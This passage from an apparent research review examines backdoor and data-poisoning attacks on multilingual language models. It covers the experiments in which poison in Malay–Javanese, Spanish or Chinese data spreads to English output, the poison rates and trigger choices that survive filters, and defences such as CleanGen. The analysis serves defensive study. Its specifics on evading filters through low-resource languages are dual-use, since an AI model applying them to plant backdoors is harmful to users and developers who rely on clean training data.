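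NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots in March 2025 on 15 false claims that the Pravda network had spread. The chatbots repeated the claims in about 33% of their answers. Later that year, *LLMs Grooming or Data Voids?*, by Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, reported a test of four chatbots in which about 5% of the answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to a Pravda site. The 33% and 5% rates aren't directly comparable, partly because some of NewsGuard's prompts assumed a false claim was true or asked the chatbot to write an article promoting it.

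The disagreement over causes matters more here than the gap between the percentages. If the claims are in a model's training data, the model could repeat them without web access. If the chatbot finds them through live search, the model itself may be unchanged, and blocking the sites would solve much of the problem. Alyukov and colleagues blame data voids, subjects on which reliable sources have published little, so that a search turns up mostly propaganda. This explanation fits small languages well, since they have fewer news outlets to fill such a void.

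Seven of the ten chatbots NewsGuard tested cited specific Pravda articles, which suggests they found them through search, because a model rarely reproduces a working link from memory. Training may also have contributed. Asking the same questions with search switched off would help to separate the two causes, though a model that still repeated a claim could have learned it from the Russian outlets that the network copies.

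Neither audit examined training data or compared a low-resource language with English. The network also publishes in English, so a chatbot that repeats one of its claims in English may not have learned it from another language. To show transfer between languages, researchers would need a claim that had appeared only in, say, Macedonian and that a model without search repeated in English.

### Why the lack of a known backdoor is weak evidence

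None of these cases involves a backdoor. There is no known public report of one that entered a production model through text in a low-resource language. This is some evidence that such attacks are rare, but how much depends on the chance that somebody would have discovered and reported one. If d is that chance, and nobody raises false alarms, then

odds of an attack after silence = odds before × (1 − d)

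Suppose someone initially thinks there is a 20% chance that such an attack has happened. Silence should lower that estimate to about 2% if d is 90%, but only to about 18% if d is 10%.

There are good reasons to think d is low. The Scots articles had no trigger, and anyone could read them and their full edit history, but they still took about seven years to become a scandal. A backdoor is much harder to notice, since a tester who works only in English is unlikely to enter a trigger in Lingala. Most companies don't publish their training data, so outsiders can't search it for suspicious pages, and a company that found a backdoor in its own model might prefer to fix it quietly.

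## Translation experiments that poison a low-resource language

There is no public case of a backdoor planted through a low-resource language, so the evidence has to come from experiments. In *Backdoor Attacks on Multilingual Machine Translation*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2024) poisoned the data for translating Malay into Javanese. They measured how much of the poison passed common filters and whether it also changed translations from Indonesian into English.

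The experiments tested attacks on encoder-decoder models, an older design that only translates. The encoder turns the source sentence into vectors, and the decoder writes the translation from them. Earlier attacks had targeted systems for just two languages, German and English: *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models* (Wallace, Zhao and colleagues, 2020), *A Targeted Attack on Black-Box Neural Machine Translation with Parallel Data Poisoning* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) and *Putting words into the system's mouth* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021).

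### The experiment

Wang and colleagues trained a single model to translate in all 30 directions between English, Indonesian, Malay, Javanese, Tagalog and Tamil. Their data came from a public translation competition in 2021 and contained 98.78 million sentence pairs. Their high-resource example, Indonesian–English, had 54.08 million pairs, while their low-resource example, Malay–Javanese, had 430,000.

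Each backdoor was meant to make the model insert a wrong word of the attacker's choice into the translation when a trigger word appeared in the source sentence. To save computing time, the researchers put eight backdoors into each model, with different words for each to minimize interference between them.

The paper reports 1,024 poisoned pairs in total but does not break that number down by backdoor. That total is about 0.24% of the Malay–Javanese data. The abstract describes the poison as less than 0.01% of the data for a low-resource pair, but that figure can only be its share of the whole training set.

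The researchers made three types of poison. Word insertion adds the trigger to a Malay sentence and the wrong word to its Javanese translation, without regard for grammar. Word replacement takes a pair that already contains the trigger and changes only the trigger's translation. Wrong-language pairs are Indonesian sentences with altered English translations, filed under Malay–Javanese.

The researchers tested each backdoor on 100 Wikipedia sentences containing the trigger and measured the attack success rate (ASR) as the share of translations that contained the planted word. They give no ASR for an unpoisoned model, though most of the planted words would rarely appear by accident.

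### What the filters kept

Wang and colleagues scored the Malay–Javanese pairs with two tools that developers use to collect translation data. For language identification (LID), they ran the 176-label version of fastText on both sentences of a pair. They also used LASER, which compares the multilingual embeddings of the two sentences and gives good translations high scores. With each tool, they dropped the lowest-scoring 20% of pairs and counted how much poison was left.

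| Type of text | Kept after LID | Kept after similarity scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Clean pairs | about 80% | about 80% |
| Word insertion | 76.1% | 90.7% |
| Word replacement | 99.9% | 97.1% |
| Wrong-language pairs | 50.7% | 99.99% |

About 80% of clean pairs stay because the filter removes the worst-scoring fifth of the corpus, and poison is too small a part of the corpus to change that share much. If the poison had the same spread of scores as the clean text, about 80% of it would stay too. A figure above 80% means that poison landed in the bottom fifth less often than clean text did. Under LID, only about one in 700 word-replacement pairs landed there.

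Wang and colleagues attribute this to the poor quality of the clean text. The Malay–Javanese data was noisy, whereas the word-replacement poison was built from simple, clean sentences written by GPT-3.5. In a noisy corpus, a filter that gives higher scores to clean text is more likely to keep such poison than the genuine data. This poison had higher LID scores than the original data, so a stricter cut-off wouldn't have solved the problem.

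Language identification removed half of the wrong-language pairs because the sentences weren't in Malay and Javanese. It probably missed the rest because much of the clean corpus scored just as badly. Similarity scoring kept nearly all the wrong-language pairs, since it ignores which language a sentence is in and each pair was a good translation apart from one word.

The paper doesn't report how much poison would survive if a developer used both tools, but the rates for each tool alone set limits. Between 67% and 76% of the word-insertion poison would remain, as would about 97% of the word-replacement poison and about 51% of the wrong-language pairs, compared with 60% to 80% of clean text. The combination would clearly have removed a larger share of poison than of clean text only for the wrong-language pairs.

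To test whether poison passes more easily in a low-resource language than in a high-resource one, Wang and colleagues used word insertion to put the same backdoors into a same-sized sample of Indonesian–English data, the high-resource pair. Poison scored better than clean text much less often there. Inserting random words even raised the average similarity score in the low-resource pair, but not in the high-resource one.

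This is close to the matched test that web filters still lack, and it supports the idea that filters are weaker in low-resource languages. But it covers only one type of poison and one language pair on each side of the comparison, and the paper graphs the result without giving pass rates. The difference may also come from noise in this Malay–Javanese collection, and filters might do better on a low-resource language with a carefully cleaned corpus.

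In an earlier test on German and English, a high-resource pair, Xu and colleagues inserted poisoned sentences into copies of 48 pairs of news pages and ran them through Bitextor, a program that extracts translations from websites. It kept 35.2% of the poisoned sentence pairs and 42.3% of the clean ones, so the filter barely distinguished them even with plenty of text and a strict setting. The overall rates can't be compared with those for Malay–Javanese, because Bitextor also has to find and align the sentences before it filters them.

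### How far the mistranslations spread

The table gives the ASR in percent for models trained from scratch. The poison was only in the Malay–Javanese data.

| Type of poison | Malay–Javanese | Indonesian–Javanese | Malay–English | Indonesian–English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word insertion | 17.7 | 22.1 | 4.8 | 13.8 |
| Word replacement | 39.8 | 34.3 | 3.7 | 13.3 |
| Wrong-language pairs | 27.4 | 16.7 | 15.9 | 19.9 |

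Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned M2M-100, an existing translation model for 100 languages, on the same data. The Indonesian–English rates were 13.1%, 13.2% and 16.9%. Rates across both training methods ranged from 13% to 20%, although the model was also trained on 54 million Indonesian–English pairs from the original data.

The abstract's figure of 20% comes from the wrong-language pairs, the type that LID caught most often. It is also the weakest evidence of transfer between languages, because the model was trained on altered Indonesian–English translations labelled as Malay–Javanese and then produced them when it translated Indonesian into English. This is a real danger in corpora full of mislabelled text, but the cause is poor sorting, and a developer who removed the mislabelled pairs would also remove the poison.

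The other two types, at 13% to 14%, are better evidence of transfer, but even their poison wasn't purely Malay and Javanese. The triggers were Indonesian words, some of which don't exist in Malay. In the examples the paper prints, the wrong word on the Javanese side is an English word, an altered name or a number, so the model had already seen the word it later wrote in English. An attack written entirely in ordinary Javanese would have to work differently, and the experiment didn't test such an attack.

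The spread also depended on the kind of word. In another experiment, the researchers used word insertion with 4,096 poisoned pairs and ten backdoors for each of seven kinds of trigger and change. The Indonesian–English ASR was 0.3% for additions to a number, 3.0% for changes to a digit, 10.2% for nonsense words, 19.3% for nouns that Malay and Indonesian share, and 32.0% for nouns that exist only in Indonesian.

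Wang and colleagues attribute these differences to competition from clean data. A number looks the same in every language that uses the same digits, so the model learns from millions of clean sentences to copy it unchanged. An Indonesian noun that doesn't exist in Malay has fewer clean examples to outweigh the poison. However, the shared nouns had the higher ASR when the model translated Indonesian into Javanese (58.2% against 39.9%). Xu and colleagues had seen the same competition in German–English, where triggers with many correct translations in the data were harder to attack.

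When Wang and colleagues increased the number of poisoned pairs, the attack success rate rose in translations into Javanese from both Malay and Indonesian. It stayed between 20% and 30% in the other directions they tested, so the extra poison didn't make the backdoors spread further.

Upsampling had mixed effects. The main experiment used a temperature of 1.5, which by the usual formula gives Malay–Javanese about 3.3 times its natural share of training. Equal shares for every language pair would give it about 15 times. In a comparison of sampling methods, equal shares produced the highest ASR for Malay–Javanese and Malay–English but the lowest for Indonesian–English, where changing the temperature made little difference. Repeating a small corpus more often therefore strengthens a backdoor in that corpus without necessarily strengthening it in a large one.

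Ordinary quality checks would probably have missed most of this poisoning. The researchers measured translation quality with BLEU, which compares a model's output with human translations on a scale from 0 to 100. Word insertion and replacement barely changed the scores. Wrong-language pairs cut the score for Malay–Javanese from 16.0 to 11.2, but the average over all translation directions stayed at 20.6, so a developer who looked only at the average would have missed the drop. Native speakers who rated 50 translations in each of two directions also found little difference between a clean model and one poisoned by word insertion.

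### Shared words and scripts

A multilingual translation model splits text in every language into pieces from one shared vocabulary, which contained 256,000 pieces in this experiment. If Malay and Indonesian spell a word the same way, the model represents it with the same pieces. A tag at the start of the sentence identifies its language.

Wang and colleagues describe the choice of each piece of the translation as a probability,

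p(t | s, c, l)

where t is the piece the model writes, s is the piece in the source sentence, c is the context and l is the language tag. In normal training, the context and tag help the model to decide what s means. Poison repeats one link between s and t so consistently that the model may come to rely on s alone. It then makes the same mistake in any language where s appears. On this account, the backdoor spreads because languages share spellings, and the model doesn't need to connect words by their meaning.

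To test the attack without a shared script, the researchers moved the poison to Tamil–Javanese, which had only about 70,000 sentence pairs. Tamil was the only one of the six languages not written in Latin letters, and the triggers were mostly Tamil words. The attack success rate was close to 90% for Tamil–Javanese and about 62% for both Tamil–English and Tamil–Indonesian. It was low for English–Javanese and zero for English–Indonesian.

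The account fits both the high and the low figures. A trigger in Tamil script rarely appears in the data for the other languages, so there are few clean examples to counteract the poison. Once the model has learned the wrong translation, it produces it when translating from Tamil into any other language. But the English word with the same meaning is made up of different tokens, so the backdoor doesn't affect it.

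For languages unlike English, this implies that the direction of translation matters a great deal. English readers who rely on translations from Tamil are heavily exposed, even though nobody poisoned the Tamil–English data, while people who enter only English text are not. The five directions tested with the Malay–Javanese poison all start from Malay or Indonesian, so that finding also concerns English as an output. An English speaker who asks a chatbot a question in English is closer to the case in which the Tamil poison had little or no effect.

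Swahili falls somewhere in between, since it uses Latin letters but shares few ordinary words with English. If attacks spread through shared spelling, names, numbers and loanwords would be the most likely to carry one from Swahili into English. Common names and numbers should make poor triggers for an attack on English because English data contains many clean examples of them. A rare name would have fewer clean examples to counteract the poison. Nobody has tested this prediction on Swahili.

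The Tamil result doesn't prove the account, because Tamil differs from Malay in more than script. It belongs to another language family, and its corpus was much smaller. Training a model on Tamil rewritten in Latin letters would help separate the effect of the script from that of the language. The account also can't hold for every kind of model. *TuBA* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a later paper on chat models by some of the same researchers, found that poisoning Chinese data also affected English.

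### Limits and later work

Wang and colleagues concede that Malay–Javanese isn't a truly low-resource pair. They chose it as a stand-in because training data for smaller languages is hard to obtain. It has 430,000 sentence pairs, and many languages have far fewer. In a smaller corpus, the same amount of poison would be mixed with less clean text, which should strengthen the backdoor within the low-resource pair. The effect on English could rise or fall, since it didn't grow with the amount of poison in this experiment.

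The model also covered only six languages, while large translation systems cover 100 or 200. Four of the six were from the same family, and the researchers deliberately chose a poisoned source language, Malay, from the same family as the target, Indonesian. A small language may have no close relative with plenty of English translations, and so lack the bridge that Indonesian provided here. But a system with more languages also has more possible bridges, and six languages are too few to show which effect is stronger.

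The paper proposes no defence beyond more careful checking of data. It notes that existing defences for translation systems depend on good language models, which low-resource languages rarely have. Its experiments measured filtering separately from the attack, so they don't show how well the backdoors would work in a model trained only on the pairs that both filters kept.

Xu and colleagues found a possible defence: when they poisoned the first stage of training and then fine-tuned the system on clean data, the attack no longer worked. The M2M-100 experiment poisoned the last stage instead, so it didn't test whether a backdoor from a low-resource language would survive clean training afterwards. The question matters for chatbots because some of the backdoors that Zhang and colleagues planted in English pretraining data survived post-training.

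No published study seems to have repeated the Malay–Javanese experiment on a current large language model. Wang and colleagues left such models out partly because those models translated worse than encoder-decoder systems at the time, especially in low-resource languages. *Detecting Stealthy Backdoor Samples based on Intra-class Distance for Large Language Models* (2025) used poisoned translation data, but only for Chinese–English and to test a way of finding the poison. A repeat would have to include English inputs, which the main experiment left out.

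## Instruction-tuning experiments on transfer between languages

The Malay–Javanese experiment did not show whether poison in one language would change a chatbot's answers in English. Two studies from 2025 come closer to an answer. They poisoned large language models during fine-tuning, when developers train an existing model further for a particular use. Transfer to English ranged from 0% to almost 100%, depending on the model, the planted behaviour and the language of the poison.

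### Poisoning without a web crawl

Instruction-tuning data consists of pairs of requests and answers, which usually come from annotators, volunteers or other language models rather than a web crawl. He et al., who call their attack TuBA, assume that an attacker contributes poisoned pairs in one or two languages to a shared annotation project.

In both studies, the researchers put their poison directly into the training set, where no language identification (LID), quality classifier or random sampling could remove it. The results therefore show whether poison spreads to English, but not whether it would reach the training set. He et al. mention the weak filters for low-resource languages as a reason for concern but did not test any.

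These experiments also favour the attacker more than pretraining does. The attacker controls a fifth of the data in one language, and the researchers test the model right after the poisoned training, before any clean training can weaken the backdoor. High transfer rates may therefore overstate what poisoned web pages could do.

### Twelve languages in BLOOM

He and colleagues worked mainly with the 7.1-billion-parameter version of BLOOM, an open multilingual model from 2022. They trained it on 60,000 pairs of instructions and answers, 5,000 in each of 12 languages: Chinese, English, French, German, Indonesian, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese, Russian, Spanish, Thai and Vietnamese. They poisoned 1,000 pairs in one language at a time, which is 20% of that language's data and 1.7% of the total. They added a short, harmless sentence to each of these instructions as the trigger and replaced the answer.

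The researchers tried four kinds of replacement response: a fixed hateful sentence in English, a refusal in English with a plausible excuse, a refusal in the language of the instruction, and an ordinary answer that begins with the name of a defunct airline. For the tests, they translated the trigger into each language. A backdoor from Chinese poison therefore worked in English only if the model treated the English trigger sentence like the Chinese one.

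With the hateful sentence, the attack success rate (ASR) in the poisoned language was always above 99%. In the other languages it averaged only 7.5% over all 132 combinations of poisoned and tested language, but it varied widely. In English, for example, the ASR was 74.3% with Chinese poison and 1.2% with Portuguese poison. Language families don't explain the pattern well, since Vietnamese poison had an ASR of 85.5% in Portuguese. Transfer between two languages could also be much stronger in one direction, as with Japanese poison tested in Korean (82.2%) and Korean poison tested in Japanese (2.3%).

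The table gives the ASR on English inputs, in percent, for each planted behaviour.

| Poisoned language | Hateful sentence | Refusal in English | Refusal in the language of the instruction | Airline name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 7.3 | 82.5 | 51.3 | 13.7 |
| Portuguese | 1.2 | 40.7 | 55.5 | 0.3 |
| Indonesian | 12.0 | 52.2 | 33.3 | 0.0 |
| Vietnamese | 49.2 | 59.7 | 27.5 | 0.0 |
| Chinese | 74.3 | 65.3 | 46.5 | 6.3 |
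| Spanish and Indonesian | 95.0 | 99.8 | 88.8 | 99.8 |

For three of the four behaviours, the poisoned answers contain English words, so the model had already seen in training what it later wrote in English. The poisoned answers for the fourth behaviour, refusing in the language of the instruction, contain no English, so they are the study's best evidence that an attack written entirely in another language can change how a model responds in English. A model trained to refuse in Spanish when it saw a Spanish sentence later refused in English on about half the inputs that contained the sentence's English translation.

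Poisoning two languages at once had a much larger effect. With the hateful sentence in both Portuguese and Vietnamese, the ASR averaged 71.3% over all 12 languages, or 65.5% without the two poisoned ones, and reached 98.5% in English. This run had twice as much poison as the others, but the quantity doesn't seem to be the main reason. When He and colleagues poisoned only 250 pairs each in Spanish and Indonesian, half the total in a single-language run, the ASR for the hateful sentence still averaged over 40%. By comparison, 1,000 pairs gave an average of 11% in Spanish alone and 13% in Indonesian alone. Perhaps a model trained to respond the same way to two different-looking sentences is more likely to connect the response with their meaning.

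An attacker who relies on weak filters would then want two languages that have them. If the second language has to be a large one such as Spanish, half of the poison must pass stronger filters.

Transfer was weakest in German, Japanese, Korean, Russian and Thai, the five languages missing from BLOOM's pretraining data. When He and colleagues poisoned Portuguese and Vietnamese together, the attack success rate (ASR) was 0.0% in German, 1.3% in Thai, 20.2% in Korean and 50.2% in Japanese, but 100% in Russian. Poisoning any of these five languages gave an ASR of at most 3.3% in English. Russian was again unusual, with an ASR of 70.2% in French and 44.8% in Spanish when it was the poisoned language.

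### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o

He and colleagues also used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to poison GPT-3.5 and an August 2024 version of GPT-4o, the strongest model in either study. They planted refusals in the language of the instruction. In GPT-4o, the average ASR over the 12 languages was 99.5% with French poison and 99.7% with Chinese poison. In GPT-3.5, it was 88.7% with Chinese poison.

These figures aren't comparable with BLOOM's, because He and colleagues fine-tuned the two OpenAI models on only one language. The poison made up 20% of all the fine-tuning data, with no clean examples in the other 11 languages to dilute it. A developer fine-tuning a chatbot for many languages would include such examples. The near-perfect rates are realistic for a company that adapts GPT-4o with a French dataset from an untrustworthy source, but they probably overstate the risk from one poisoned language in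 a multilingual dataset.

The claim that the attack works in 26 languages comes from another test, in which He et al. gave GPT-4o an instruction and trigger in the poisoned language, French or Chinese, and asked it to answer in another language. It refused more than 98% of prompts in every language except Yoruba, where it refused 95.7% after French poisoning and 88.7% after Chinese poisoning.

The 26 languages include Yoruba, Hausa, Somali, Zulu and Lao, but the model only had to respond in them. None of the triggers or poison was in Yoruba. The test shows that GPT-4o can write a refusal in Yoruba after reading a French trigger, which is much easier than connecting a Yoruba trigger with a French one. It doesn't show whether Yoruba poison would affect English.

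### A poisoned toxicity classifier

Beniwal, Panda and colleagues (2025), in *Char-mander Use mBackdoor!*, planted backdoors in three chat models while training them to rate the toxicity of text. The models were Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 7B and Aya Expanse 8B, which was built specifically for multilingual use. The training data contained 4,000 sentences in each of six languages, with labels on a four-step scale from non-toxic to highly toxic. The researchers poisoned one language at a time by adding a trigger word to neutral sentences and changing their labels to toxic.

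They poisoned 600, 800 or 1,000 sentences, which is 2.5%, 3.3% or 4.2% of all the data. The table gives the ASR (%) on English sentences when 800 sentences were poisoned and the trigger was a rare, meaningless string of letters.

| Poisoned language | Aya | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 0.6 | 1.0 | 98.8 |
| Italian | 0.0 | 2.6 | 97.8 |
| Portuguese | 0.6 | 0.2 | 86.2 |
| German | 1.4 | 0.8 | 46.8 |
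| Hindi | 0.8 | 4.6 | 0.4 |

The difference between the models is striking, but Gemma's high rates were unstable, so any single figure for it is weak evidence. A backdoor planted with Spanish poison worked in English 49.4% of the time with 600 poisoned sentences, 98.8% with 800 and 0% with 1,000. More poison should not make a backdoor vanish, so something else about the training must have varied. Beniwal and colleagues report trying several learning rates, lengths of training and other settings. Another sign of uneven training is that the Gemma model without any poison rated only 64.8% of the English test sentences correctly, compared with 82.6% for the one with 800 poisoned Spanish sentences.

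The result for Hindi is more reliable because it held for nearly every trigger. Beniwal and colleagues tested 13 triggers, three models and three amounts of poison. When the poisoned sentences were in Hindi, the ASR on English sentences was at most 13.2%, except in Gemma with one German trigger word. In that case, the model's accuracy on clean English text had fallen below a third, not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four labels. The backdoor usually worked in Hindi. For instance, with a company name as the trigger and 1,000 poisoned sentences, the ASR in Gemma was 98.2% on Hindi sentences and 0% on English ones.

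Hindi is the closest either study comes to poisoning a low-resource language, but it is a poor example because it has hundreds of millions of speakers. Beniwal and colleagues describe their Hindi results as low-resource at one point, but elsewhere they leave medium- and low-resource languages to future work.

The summary figures in *Char-mander Use mBackdoor!* (Beniwal, Panda and Singh, 2025) can mislead. The preprint gives average success rates of 71.6% for Gemma, 18.4% for Llama and 13.5% for Aya. The published version covers the same six languages but uses 13 triggers instead of three, and it gives averages of 66.8%, 54.3% and 41.4%. These match the sums of each model's averages for three language families. The means are 22.3%, 18.1% and 13.8%.

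Even the means include the poisoned language. A backdoor that always worked in the poisoned language and never in the other five would have a mean of 16.7%, so Aya's 13.8% is what one would expect with no transfer. Without the poisoned language, the mean for the setting in the table is 1.2% in Aya, 10.9% in Llama and 66.4% in Gemma.

An attacker could also backdoor a toxicity classifier used to filter web data, so that it discards harmless pages containing a trigger word. Making the filter keep toxic pages that contain the trigger would be more useful for poisoning, but Beniwal and colleagues did not test this. They changed only neutral sentences, for ethical reasons.

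### What the two studies have in common

The studies differ in almost every choice that could affect transfer.

| | He and colleagues, main BLOOM test | Beniwal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Following instructions | Rating toxicity |
| Languages in training | 12 | 6 |
| Poisoned examples | 1,000 of 60,000 (1.7%) | 800 of 24,000 (3.3%) |
| Share of the poisoned language | 20% | 20% |
| Trigger | A sentence, translated for each test language | A word, usually the same in each test language |
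| Planted behaviour | A hateful sentence, a refusal or a brand name | A wrong label |
| Trained parameters | The model's own | A small added set |

In both experiments, the poison made up 20% of one language's data. Its overall share was higher in the toxicity experiment (3.3% versus 1.7%) mainly because that dataset has half as many languages.

The trigger probably matters more. If the trigger is the same word in every language, a model can react to its spelling alone, as the translation experiments suggested, while recognizing a translated sentence requires some understanding of its meaning. He et al. compared the two in BLOOM by using the English trigger sentence in all languages. The average ASR rose above 95% for the hateful sentence, the English refusal and the airline name, about 35 points higher than with translated triggers.

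Beniwal and colleagues also tested their meaningless trigger string in both Latin letters and Devanagari, the script of Hindi. They concluded that transfer doesn't depend on similar scripts, but their detailed figures for Gemma suggest otherwise. With 800 poisoned sentences, English poison reached Hindi at 92.6% when the trigger was in Latin letters but at 0.4% when it was in Devanagari. The averages hide this difference because most of the language pairs don't involve Hindi.

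Still, a trigger that is spelled the same across languages doesn't always transfer a backdoor between them. The same string had little effect on Aya outside the poisoned language, and a company name in Latin letters did not transfer a backdoor from Hindi to English. A model can apparently learn to respond to a word only when the surrounding text is in a certain language.

### Do stronger models transfer more?

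He and colleagues argue that a backdoor spreads more easily between a model's languages the more capable the model is. This is plausible, since a capable multilingual model should treat a sentence and its translation alike. Their results support the idea within a single family of models. As BLOOM grew from 560 million to 7.1 billion parameters, the average ASR rose, and it almost doubled for refusals in the language of the instruction. Poison in English had an average ASR of 70.8% in GPT-3.5 and 97.0% in GPT-4o.

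Comparisons between model families fit this pattern less well. Gemma had an average ASR of 95% for three of the behaviours, higher than BLOOM's, and He and colleagues attribute this to Gemma's general strength. But Llama 3, which outperforms Gemma on several public benchmarks, averaged below 12% for the hateful sentence and the English refusal, partly because it often produced the hateful text or the refusal in the user's language, which the test did not count. Its rates rose when He and colleagues included such answers, but they were still lower overall than the other models' rates.

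The toxicity experiment adds a second counterexample. Aya showed the least transfer, even though its developers designed it for multilingual use and its accuracy on clean text was about the same as Llama's. Gemma showed the most in both studies, although it is the oldest of the three models in the toxicity experiment. The ranking may depend on how a model was built and trained as much as on how capable it is.

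Li and colleagues re-ran a simplified version of TuBA on three models with 1 to 4 billion parameters and found no transfer. They used 6,000 pairs in English, Chinese and French, and poisoned 200 of the 2,000 pairs in either English or Chinese. The poison was meant to make the model insert a restaurant brand into its answers. In all 24 combinations of model, type of poison and language, the ASR outside the poisoned language was 0%. They consider this consistent with the idea that small models lack the multilingual ability that transfer requires.

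This null result is only weak evidence. In the 3-billion-parameter Llama, English poison worked on at most 1% of English inputs, so there was hardly any backdoor to transfer. Brand names were also the behaviour that spread least when He and colleagues poisoned one language in BLOOM. Vietnamese and Indonesian poison never produced the airline name in English, even in the 7.1-billion-parameter model. The re-run therefore doesn't show how much of the result was due to model size and how much to the difficult behaviour and the smaller number of poisoned examples.

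The evidence better supports the narrower claim that, within one model family, larger or newer models tend to transfer more between languages. This doesn't show that poison in any language will reach an English-speaking user of a strong model, because it doesn't account for how well the model knows the language of the poison.

### Into a weak language and out of one

Poison can spread from a language that a model handles well to one that it handles badly, or the other way round. If it spreads the first way, attacks in English or French put speakers of small languages at risk. An attacker could use weak filters in a small language to affect the model's English output only if poison spreads the second way.

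The table compares success rates (in percent) for the two directions, covering languages in which the model was weak or had comparatively little text.

| Model | Language | Out of this language | Into this language |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | Thai | 0.0 (to English) | 1.7 (from English) |
| GPT-3.5 | Thai | 3.7 (average over other languages) | 66.1 (average from European languages) |
| GPT-4o | Thai | 95.0 (average over other languages) | 99.4 (average from European languages) |
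| Gemma | Hindi | 0.4 (to English) | 92.6 (from English, trigger in Latin letters) |

In GPT-3.5, poison spread into Thai far more easily than out of it. He et al. suspect that the model had too little training in Thai. If so, that training may have been enough for the model to recognise a Thai translation of a trigger it had learned in French, but not enough for it to learn a trigger's general meaning from Thai examples. It could still memorise the Thai trigger sentence, so the backdoor worked in Thai.

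The GPT-4o result shows that this barrier is not permanent. Poison in Thai barely transferred in GPT-3.5 but transferred almost completely in GPT-4o. However, the web has much more text in Thai than in Lao or Yoruba, and GPT-4o may well handle some languages as poorly as GPT-3.5 handled Thai.

Filters are weakest in languages with little text, which helps an attacker, but models also learn the least about these languages, and poison in a language a model barely knows seems to stay in that language. The most dangerous languages would be those that models have learned to understand but that filters don't yet handle well. This group could grow, because models can learn a small language partly from related ones, while a toxicity filter needs someone to collect and label examples.

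Neither study tested this directly. A suitable experiment would poison instruction data in languages such as Swahili, Lao and Yoruba, with each trigger and answer entirely in one language, and then test the model on English inputs containing the translated trigger. It should include clean data in many languages, as the BLOOM experiment did, and repeat each run several times because Gemma's results varied so much. Measuring how well the model understands each language before the attack could show whether comprehension predicts transfer to English or whether some other property of the language matters more.

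### Defences against a transferred backdoor

He et al. tested four defences on BLOOM after poisoning its Spanish and Indonesian instruction-tuning data. The first, ONION, uses a separate language model to find and delete words that look out of place in a user's input. The second, clean fine-tuning, trains the poisoned model further on harmless data, here 500 pairs in each of the 12 languages. The third, BEEAR, searches for changes to the model's internal representations that bring out unwanted behaviour, then trains the model to behave well despite them.

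CleanGen compares the poisoned model with a second, reference model while it writes. For each token, it calculates

s = P_model(token) / P_reference(token)

where each P is the probability that a model gives the token in that context. If s is at least 20, CleanGen treats the token as suspicious and replaces it with one from the reference model. A planted hateful sentence scores high because the poisoned model considers it almost certain and a clean model considers it very unlikely.

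The table gives the ASR in percent. The first column of figures is an average over the test languages, and the others are for English inputs.

| Defence | Hateful sentence, average | Hateful sentence, English | Refusal in English | Refusal in the language of the instruction | Airline name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6 | 95.0 | 99.8 | 88.8 | 99.8 |
| ONION | 51.9 | 73.5 | 75.8 | 52.3 | 36.0 |
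| Clean fine-tuning | 53.9 | 74.8 | 93.5 | 86.5 | 84.5 |
| BEEAR | 54.7 | 77.8 | 84.3 | 80.5 | 91.2 |
| CleanGen | 0.0 | 0.0 | 10.3 | 7.0 | 0.0 |

The first three defences only reduced the average for the hateful sentence to between 52% and 55%. ONION's figure leaves out Chinese, where the backdoor was strong. The average over the remaining 11 languages without any defence is 58.8%, so ONION's real improvement is about 7 points, not 10.

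ONION helped mainly in English and French. It reduced the ASR for the hateful sentence from 98.7% to 51.3% in French but made no difference in Portuguese or Indonesian. It did little for GPT-4o, whose average ASR was still 89.3% with French poison and 82.9% with Chinese poison.

Clean fine-tuning worked in an earlier German–English translation experiment, but it barely affected BLOOM's refusals, probably because the clean pairs did not contain the trigger. Ordinary post-training on clean conversations may have the same limitation.

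CleanGen was the only effective defence, but it requires a reference model without the same backdoor. He and colleagues used another copy of BLOOM, trained on a clean version of the same data, which is about as favourable as a test can be. They argue that a developer who already had such a model would have little reason to train on suspicious data. When they used reference models with backdoors of their own, CleanGen still removed the target model's backdoor completely but introduced the reference model's, with an average ASR of 60.8% when both models had the same trigger and 55.3% when they had different ones.

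The objection is less serious for poison that comes from a small language. To protect English users, a developer could use a reference model trained only on English. Restricting its training data to English would have removed almost all the Swahili or Lao pages, along with any poison in them. The reference model would not need to match the main model in other languages, because it would check only English answers. He and colleagues did not test this arrangement, and a weaker reference model might also replace good answers to which it assigns low probability. Running a second model also adds computation to every answer.

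None of the four defences examines the training data, where this poison would have been easy to find. A fifth of the Spanish instructions ended with the same sentence, which a program that counts repeated sentences could have detected without understanding Spanish. He and colleagues acknowledge that inserted sentences are easy to spot, so they also tried a famous person's name and a broad topic as triggers. Both had near-perfect success rates in GPT-4o in all the languages tested.

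When the trigger was a topic, BLOOM produced the hateful sentence for 91.0% of English inputs, 78.0% of German ones and 98.5% of Japanese ones, although using an inserted sentence as the trigger had barely worked in German or Japanese. The attack success rate in Indonesian was only 9.0%, even though Indonesian was one of the two poisoned languages, so this experiment may have had its own problems. But if topic triggers transfer to more languages than sentence triggers, a search for repeated text would miss the triggers that transfer best.

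## Pretraining backdoors and evidence from inside the model

The multilingual chat experiments planted poison in fine-tuning data and tested the models right afterwards. Poison from the web mostly enters earlier, in pretraining, where it has to take effect despite trillions of words of clean text and then survive post-training. Two European projects have released open models with harmless backdoors planted at this stage, so that other researchers can study how such backdoors work.

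### Two models with planted backdoors

*GAPERON* (Godey, Antoun and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models for English, French and program code, trained at the French research institute Inria. The developers gave the models two backdoors, each with a trigger of three Latin words. Each poisoned text begins as an ordinary English passage and switches language at the trigger, to French for one trigger and to German for the other. The developers spread 25,600 such texts per trigger over all of pretraining, and each text appeared once.

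The test used 1,000 English documents from a newer web crawl and measured how often a trigger made the model switch to the intended language.

| Parameters | Switched to French (%) | Switched to German (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 91.2 | 89.6 |
| 8 billion | 98.9 | 98.3 |
| 24 billion | 99.3 | 99.0 |

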